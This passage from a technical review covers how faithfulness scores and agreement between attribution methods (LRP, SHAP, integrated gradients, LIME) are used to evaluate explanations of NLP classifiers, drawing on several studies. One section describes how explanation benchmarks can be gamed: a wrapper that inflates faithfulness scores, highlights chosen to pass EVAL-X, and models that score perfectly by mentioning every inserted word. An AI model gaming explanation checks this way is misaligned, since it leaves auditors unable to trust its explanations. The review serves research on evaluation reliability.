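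Finding the limits takes a lot of computation. Trying every order is possible only for very short texts, so Edin and colleagues keep only the most promising partial orders at each step. Keeping five takes about 50,000 model runs for a text of 100 words, compared with 100 runs for the ordinary score. This took about a minute on a powerful graphics processor, and a text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. Stable results on AG News required keeping 1,000 partial orders. Normalization also does not solve the problem of unnatural inputs, because it finds the limits by masking words in the same way.

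### Raising a score without a better explanation

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, raised faithfulness scores by exploiting the difference between complete and altered texts. They trained a detector to recognize whether an input was an ordinary text, a text with its highlighted words missing, or the highlighted words alone. A wrapper passed ordinary texts to the classifier unchanged. It set the probability of the predicted class to 0 when the highlighted words were missing and to 1 when only those words were present.

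The table shows results on film reviews, with the top 10% of words as the explanation. Hsia and colleagues reverse the sign of sufficiency, but the table uses the earlier definition, so lower sufficiency is better.

| Method | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
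| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The classifier's F1 score on the original reviews stayed at 92.4. Comprehensiveness for random words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, higher than any real method achieved without the wrapper. Sufficiency had less room to improve, because the original classifier already gave the predicted class an average probability of 85.8% when given only the highlighted words. On some other datasets, the detector mistook a few ordinary texts for altered ones, and the F1 score fell by up to 1.5 points.

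This manipulation changes the classifier, not the explanation. It is a serious problem for a benchmark that rewards developers for building "explainable" classifiers, but it does not affect a comparison of LRP and gradient × input on a fixed, unmanipulated classifier.

Training on masked texts does not rule out manipulation either. Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, which uses a separate evaluator trained on randomly masked texts to predict the true label from the highlighted words alone. If the evaluator does much worse than it would on full texts, the explanation may be encoding the label arbitrarily, for example with a full stop for positive and a comma for negative. To get around this check, they highlighted the words in each review that were most typical of the classifier's predicted label in the training data. With ten such words, the evaluator reached 83.7% accuracy, compared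 with the classifier's 92.5% on full reviews, a gap small enough to pass, although the highlights revealed nothing about how the classifier had reached its prediction. This attack succeeds because a separate model does the evaluation, so it does not directly undermine Madsen and colleagues' approach, which tests the classifier itself.

Scores for written explanations can have similar loopholes. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (2025) calls a score gameable if a model can do well on it even when the things its explanations mention are statistically unrelated to the things that affect its predictions. One existing test adds a word to the input and, if the prediction changes, checks whether the explanation mentions that word. A model can get a perfect score by mentioning every added word, whether or not the word affected its prediction.

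A researcher can also favour one method through the choice of score settings, without changing the classifier or the explanations. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) points out that faithfulness scores have at least three settings to choose, whereas scores that check whether relevance falls in a known region usually have one or none. In the three-word review, blanking two words instead of one reversed the ranking under infidelity. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions. Reporting them lets readers repeat the test with other settings but does not show how many settings the researcher tried first, so it is safer to fix the settings before comparing the methods.

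## What agreement between methods shows

Faithfulness scores can rank the same explanations differently, so researchers often also check whether a second explanation method picks the same words. Agreement is good evidence if the two methods tend to make different mistakes, but many popular methods make the same ones because they start from the same gradients or mask words in the same way.

### Measures of agreement

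In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) asked 25 data scientists what they count as disagreement between two explanations. Most said that explanations disagree if they have different top features (21 people), opposite signs (19) or a different order among the top features (18). Twenty-four said that the values are not comparable, since LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values. The usual measures therefore compare which features are selected, their ranks and their signs.

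Suppose two methods explain the "positive" score of the review "Slow start but superb ending". Method B never gives a negative relevance.

| Word | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| slow | −3 | 4 |
| start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| but | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| superb | 4 | 3 |
| ending | 1 | 1 |

Both methods give their largest absolute relevances to "slow" and "superb", but in a different order and with different signs for "slow".

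| Measure | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Top-2 overlap | Share of the top two words that both methods select | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share of the top two words in the same position | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share of the top two words that both select with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Spearman correlation, absolute relevances | Ranks of all five words, ignoring signs | 0.9 |
| Spearman correlation, signed relevances | Ranks from most positive to most negative | 0 |

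Kendall's correlation, another common measure, is the number of word pairs that both methods put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite order, all divided by the total number of pairs. With signed relevances, six of the ten pairs are in the same order and four are not, so the correlation is 0.2. These two explanations therefore agree perfectly, moderately or not at all, depending on the measure.

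Rank agreement is especially strict. If two methods produce the same list except that one puts an extra word at the top, every later word moves down a place, so their top 11 words share ten members but have zero rank agreement. Rank agreement also has a lower chance level than overlap. In a text of 44 words, two random selections of 11 overlap by 25% on average, while their average rank agreement is only about 2%.

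### Agreement on real classifiers

In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) explained a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT with LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of Shapley values, Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP. They measured Kendall's correlation between the methods over all the tokens of 500 test texts from each of five datasets. The average correlation was 0.27 overall, 0.43 for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. The table shows the correlations for some pairs of methods.

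| Methods and dataset | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, SST-2 | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, IMDb | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| LIME and integrated gradients, SST-2 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| LIME and DeepLIFT, SST-2 | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, SST-2 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Agreement was lower in DistilBERT than in the LSTM, and DeepLIFT's very low correlations with LIME and integrated gradients in DistilBERT only partly explain the drop. The correlation between LIME and integrated gradients, averaged over the five datasets, also fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In the LSTM, agreement was lower on tasks that compare two sentences than on film reviews. Methods that share a theory can also disagree. Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP both approximate Shapley values, but their average correlation across the two models was only 0.28.

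Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on an LSTM that sorts news sentences by topic. They used the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but the measure is strict, so such low values are less worrying than they seem. The plain gradient and gradient × input shared 61% of their top words, well above the 25% expected by chance. LIME's rank correlations with the other methods were about 0.4 to 0.6, and KernelSHAP's were about 0.2 to 0.4.

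A correlation over every token also gives weight to words that hardly matter. Neely and colleagues point out that a few strongly positive or negative words usually determine sentiment, and that even people may not know how to rank the rest. Two methods could therefore agree on the important words and still have a low correlation. Comparing only the top word carries the opposite risk of overstating agreement. In the newsgroup explanations, SA and LRP usually chose the same top word but rarely the same top four.

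### When a shared answer is probably right

Agreement between two methods can be evidence that both are right. Suppose one word among ten is decisive, and each method finds it 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the errors are also spread evenly over the nine other words, the methods choose the same wrong word with probability 0.09/9 = 0.01. They therefore agree half the time, and when they agree, they are right in 0.49/0.50 = 98% of cases.

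That result assumes that the methods' errors are independent and also spread across different words. If both methods pick the full stop whenever they are wrong, they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.09 instead of 0.01. The table also includes methods that sometimes or always copy each other.

| Errors of the two methods | How often they agree | How often a shared answer is right |
|---|---|---|
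| Independent, spread evenly | 50% | 98% |
| Independent, always on the same wrong word | 58% | 84% |
| One method copies the other half the time | 75% | 79% |
| Identical | 100% | 70% |

Each method is right 70% of the time in every row, but when the two agree more often, their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. The agreement rate alone doesn't show whether both methods are accurate or both make the same errors.

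In practice, explanation methods' errors aren't spread evenly across a text. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and its successor ModernBERT on artificial 20-token sequences with random labels, so no token or position could predict the label. They then recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked first. On sequences of full stops and commas, the plain gradient ranked some positions first much more often than others. Its distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 for BERT and 0.66 for ModernBERT, compared with 0.23 and 0.07 for LIME. With ModernBERT, the gradient's bias was towards the start of the sequence. Two methods that are both biased towards the start of a text will often agree there, whatever the classifier does.

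Kamp and colleagues also asked whether the method that differs most from the others is the least trustworthy. In all six combinations of dataset and model, this outlier had the strongest position bias, and in four of the six it had the strongest bias towards particular tokens. Close agreement with the others was a less reliable sign of low bias. The pattern partly follows from the comparison itself, because if most methods choose positions fairly evenly, the one that differs most from them must choose positions unevenly. A network trained on random labels may also depend more on some positions than others, in which case part of the apparent bias would correctly describe the network.

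Natural text about causes and effects showed a similar pattern. For texts with causal statements, the outlier was integrated gradients in BERT and a version of SHAP in ModernBERT, and in both models it was again the most biased method. An outlier is therefore worth checking, but the method to discard is not always the same.

### Methods built on the same slopes

SA, gradient × input and integrated gradients all use slopes of the class score, and LRP with the ε-rule is nearly the same as gradient × input in ReLU networks. When the slope at the input text is misleading, several of these methods give wrong explanations at once.

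Sarpong and Commey give an example with one input, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. Raising x from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0 to 0.993, but at x = 1 the curve is almost flat, with a slope of 0.034. Gradient × input therefore gives x a relevance of 0.034, and SA gives it about 0.001. Integrated gradients gives it 0.993 because it includes the steep part of the curve. A majority vote among the three methods would understate how much x contributed.

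Methods can also agree because they represent a missing input in the same way. The XAI-Units benchmark by Lee and colleagues includes models in which zero is meaningful, such as a heart rate of 0 in a medical prediction. Gradient × input, integrated gradients from a zero baseline and leave-one-out with zero as the replacement value all give that input a relevance of 0. They would do so for any model, because all three treat zero as a missing input.

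When one explanation method builds on another, agreement between them adds little evidence, so Neely and colleagues exclude closely related pairs from their averages. For example, integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP agree at 0.97 for the LSTM on SST-2, but Grad-SHAP builds on integrated gradients. Agreement between LRP and leave-one-out is more informative because leave-one-out changes the text and reruns the classifier, though both methods can still miss the same words.

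### Two words that can replace each other

Let the class score be

f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂),

where each of two words has the value 1 when present and 0 when blanked. With both words present, the ReLU receives −1 and returns 0, so f = 1. With one word, it receives 0 and f is still 1. With neither, it receives 1 and f = 0. Either word is enough, as when a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant".

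| Method | First word | Second word |
|---|---|---|
| SA | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × input | 0 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, biases absorb relevance | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, biases shared among inputs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The inactive ReLU makes both slopes zero, so SA and gradient × input return zero. Leave-one-out also returns zero because removing either word alone leaves the score at 1. The ε-rule assigns the whole score to the output's bias of 1, so the words get no relevance. All four methods agree in giving both words zero, yet removing both lowers the score from 1 to 0.

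All four methods correctly show that slightly changing either word, or removing just one of them, has no effect. It is a mistake to conclude from this that the words played no part in the prediction.

LRP with shared biases gives each word the expected 0.5 at (1, 1), but this even split comes from the symmetry of the example and does not reflect the fact that the words are substitutes. The output's bias passes its relevance of 1 to the hidden neuron. That neuron has a bias of 1 and a total of −1, so each word receives (−1 + 0.5)/(−1) = 0.5. If the first word instead has the value 2 and the second is blank, the total is still −1, but the rule gives the words 1.5 and −0.5. The blank word then counts as evidence against the class, although adding or removing it changes nothing.

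Deleting pairs of words would reveal the dependence directly. However, a 50-word text has 1,225 pairs, so this takes far more computation than deleting words one at a time. It also misses the dependence when any one of three words is enough to support the conclusion.

### Tests with random weights

Two methods may also agree because both reflect properties of the input text rather than what the classifier has learned. For instance, if two words have equal gradients but one has an embedding three times as long, gradient × input can give that word three times the relevance. Words with longer embeddings could also receive more relevance in an untrained network.

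Sarpong and Commey describe two checks that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018. In one, the researcher replaces the trained weights with random ones and explains the same inputs again. In the other, the researcher trains the model on shuffled labels. The explanations should change considerably in both cases. Passing both checks is necessary but not sufficient, because a program that used the model's weights to generate random relevances would also pass without explaining anything.

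Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, ran a version of the first check on four datasets and four transformers. They compared the top 25% of tokens from a trained classifier with those from two others, one trained in the same way from a different random start and one whose upper layers had random weights. The table gives the average intersection over union in percent, for which random selections would score about 14%. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input.

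| Method | Retrained classifier | Random upper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Gradient length, which ranks words as sensitivity analysis does, and SmoothGrad each selected much the same words whether or not the upper layers had learned the task. The two methods could therefore agree just as well on a classifier that had learned nothing about sentiment. KernelSHAP depended much more on the trained layers.

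Zafar and colleagues randomized only the layers above the pretrained encoder, which makes up most of the network. The encoder still determined how strongly each token affected the upper layers, so the gradient may have reflected the encoder as well as the text. A fully random network would be a stricter control. They also reduced integrated gradients to the length of each word's vector, which removes the signs, so their results don't apply directly to the usual signed version.

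The second claimed failure is that explanations of the untrained classifiers did better than random word rankings in a deletion test. This criticism is less convincing, because an untrained classifier still computes some function of the text, and a faithful method should find the words that affect its output. The result does show that an explanation can beat random rankings in this test without describing anything the classifier learned.

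Scoring whole sentences instead of words may make explanations more robust in some cases. *More Than Words* (2021) repeated both comparisons and found that, in 49% of cases, SHAP's top sentences for a trained BERT classifier of film reviews had no overlap with those for the untrained version. On a Wikipedia dataset, however, word scores were more robust than sentence scores.

### Explanations of different models

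If one method gives similar explanations for many trained models, the similarity may be a property of the models. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, measured how much attention each token receives, averaged over a model's attention heads and output positions. Across 67 language models, each model's attention profile correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the others on the same document and at 0.02 with their consensus on a different one. For 16 models, they also estimated each token's influence from gradients, and these estimates agreed with the consensus at 0.77.

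The maps therefore follow the text closely, but they may still be right. Maiorca and colleagues prove that two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same next-word probabilities must also have similar patterns of slopes. Models trained on similar language could really depend on the same tokens. However, the measures Maiorca and colleagues use don't have a target class, so they can't show which label a token supports.

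*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines whether an open language model can explain the answers of a closed one. It measured how removing sentences from yes/no questions affected each model's answer. Agreement between models on these effects had a median of 0.45, and for every pair it was lower than the agreement between their predictions. The highest value, 0.83, came from two closely related 70-billion-parameter Llama models. For a representative pair, the size of the internal change after a deletion matched well (r² = 0.86), but its direction relative to the answer did not (r² = 0.20). Models may therefore agree on which parts of a text have a large effect but disagree on which answer those parts favour.

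Explanations can vary even between copies of one model. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, trained the French model CamemBERT 200 times to separate news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. The seed set the initial weights of the final layers, the order of the training texts and which neurons were temporarily switched off during training. The 100 most accurate models had accuracies between 95.4% and 96.6%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

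The team used a transformer version of LRP to explain why 100 models had all labelled two short texts as news. The correlation between the models' explanations was 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other. For one news article, the explanations for two models highlighted punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the explanation for another highlighted words for political actors, such as "parties", "government" and "the European Union". A reader's impression of what separates news from opinion would depend heavily on which explanation they saw.

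Two texts are too few to estimate how large the variation usually is, and the study doesn't establish whether LRP or the models caused it. Suppose one classifier relies on "superb" and another on "brilliant", and both label every test review correctly because the two words always occur together. A faithful method should still explain them differently. Zafar and colleagues treat classifiers with mostly identical predictions as almost functionally equivalent, but their behaviour could still differ on altered texts. Deleting the highlighted words from each model's input would help separate real differences from noise in the method. If deleting the words highlighted for one model strongly affects that model and hardly affects the other, the difference between the explanations is probably real.

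Bogaert and colleagues also trained a logistic regression on nineteen linguistic features. It always converged to the same solution, so its explanation never changed, but its accuracy was only 88.9%. Explaining this simpler model doesn't show what CamemBERT does.

### Disagreement without error

Krishna and colleagues compared explanation methods on a neural network that predicts the risk of reoffending from seven features. The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed strongly with integrated gradients, but the plain gradient disagreed strongly with both gradient × input and integrated gradients. We would expect this pattern if the gradient and SmoothGrad describe slopes while the other two describe contributions. The two pairs of methods can then rank the features differently and both be correct.

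Sarpong and Commey argue that comparing methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share choices such as the baseline and the definition of absence. Otherwise, a difference between methods may reflect those choices. Neely and colleagues add that a ranking captures only part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. They object to judging an explanation method by its agreement with others, a practice that began with a 2019 study by Jain and Wallace, who doubted attention weights as explanations partly because they correlated weakly with gradient × input and leave-one-out. By that standard, at most one of the methods that Neely and colleagues compared could be close to the ideal, and the correlations would not show which one.

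Practitioners rarely have a systematic way to resolve such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and data scientists pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would trust. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Shanklin and colleagues show that faithfulness scores don't always resolve these conflicts either.

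*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes making agreement between explanation methods part of a model's training objective. This could be useful if the trained model behaves more linearly, because contribution methods would then agree as a result of how the model works. But training could also raise agreement only for the methods and texts it includes. A researcher would need to test whether the explanations predict the new model's behaviour better, as well as whether they match.

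Disagreement between methods can also suggest a useful experiment. If SA ranks "ride" highly for sci.space but LRP gives it negative relevance, deleting the word from the post can test whether LRP has the sign right. A rise in the sci.space score would show that the word counted against that class.

### Agreement compared with measured effects

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared attributions with the results of interventions inside GPT-2. They scored internal features instead of words. They extracted these features from one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from the features, and explained the probes with SHAP,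 integrated gradients and gradient × input.

Effects were measured by increasing 116 features one at a time and recording how far GPT-2's next-word prediction shifted toward "wonderful" or "awful". The table gives the rank correlation between attributions and effects, for both size and direction.

| Probe and method | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural network, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
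| Neural network, gradient × input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Linear, all three methods | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear, raw weights of the probe | 0.10 | 0.41 |

On the neural network probe, the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, much more strongly than any of them correlated with the measured effects. On the linear probe, the methods are mathematically identical, so their perfect agreement is not evidence that they get the direction of the effects right. The probe's raw weights matched that direction much better.

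Averaging causes part of the failure on direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average attribution is its weight times the difference between its mean in 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 reference sentences. Both sets come from the same collection, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and its sign is close to arbitrary. Attributions for individual sentences avoid this problem, but among features active in a sentence, SHAP's correlation with the direction of the effect was still weak, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network.

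Also, the attributions explain a probe's prediction of sentiment, while the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of next word. SHAP describes the linear probe exactly, but it could still predict GPT-2's behaviour poorly if GPT-2 doesn't use the probe's features in the same way. The low correlations therefore don't prove that the methods misdescribe the probes, but they do show that close agreement between methods can't replace measuring an effect on the output of interest.

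Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the cause of each change. When they added a clause expressing sentiment, SHAP distinguished features that changed from those that didn't with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the score was 0.52. They suspect that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. An explanation method may therefore work for evidence present in a text but not for missing evidence.

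### What correct word scores leave out

Two methods can agree, and both be right, without showing how the words combine to produce the score. The next table compares three score functions for a text of two words, where each word has the value 1. All three functions give a score of 1, and both Shapley values and integrated gradients from a zero baseline assign 0.5 to each word.

| Score function | Relationship between the words | Score after deleting one |
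|---|---|---|
| x₁ · x₂ | Both are necessary | 0 |
| (x₁ + x₂) / 2 | They contribute independently | 0.5 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) | Either is enough | 1 |

A heatmap would look the same for all three functions, although deleting a word affects each one differently. To tell them apart, a researcher has to delete the words separately and together, or use a method that also scores interactions between words.

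Highlighting also loses word order. "Funny, not sad" and "sad, not funny" contain the same three words, and highlighting all of them doesn't show that swapping "funny" and "sad" would reverse the judgement. In the planted-token experiments by Bastings and colleagues, a method got full marks on the ordered pair if it ranked both tokens at the top. A developer could not tell from the token scores alone that the label depended on which token came first.

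Some evidence doesn't belong to any particular word. The logistic regression that Bogaert and colleagues trained uses average word length and the variety of an article's vocabulary, but their word-level maps leave out both, even though the model's formula is fully known. Word-level maps also can't highlight a missing word, such as a greeting whose absence might lead a classifier to treat a letter as informal.

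Suppose a prompt lists prices of $4, $5 and $6 and a 20% discount, and a language model writing out its reasoning produces "15" before it answers "12". The "15" may have a strong direct influence on the answer, but someone checking the answer also needs to know that it came from the three prices. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses a graph to account for such intermediate steps. In tests that perturbed the input on two question-answering datasets, the graphs did better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, by 11% on average. On mathematics problems the average improvement was 16%. These tests measure how well the scores identify influential input, so they don't check each link in the graph. Changing the written "15" to another number and observing the answer would directly test the link between the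 two.
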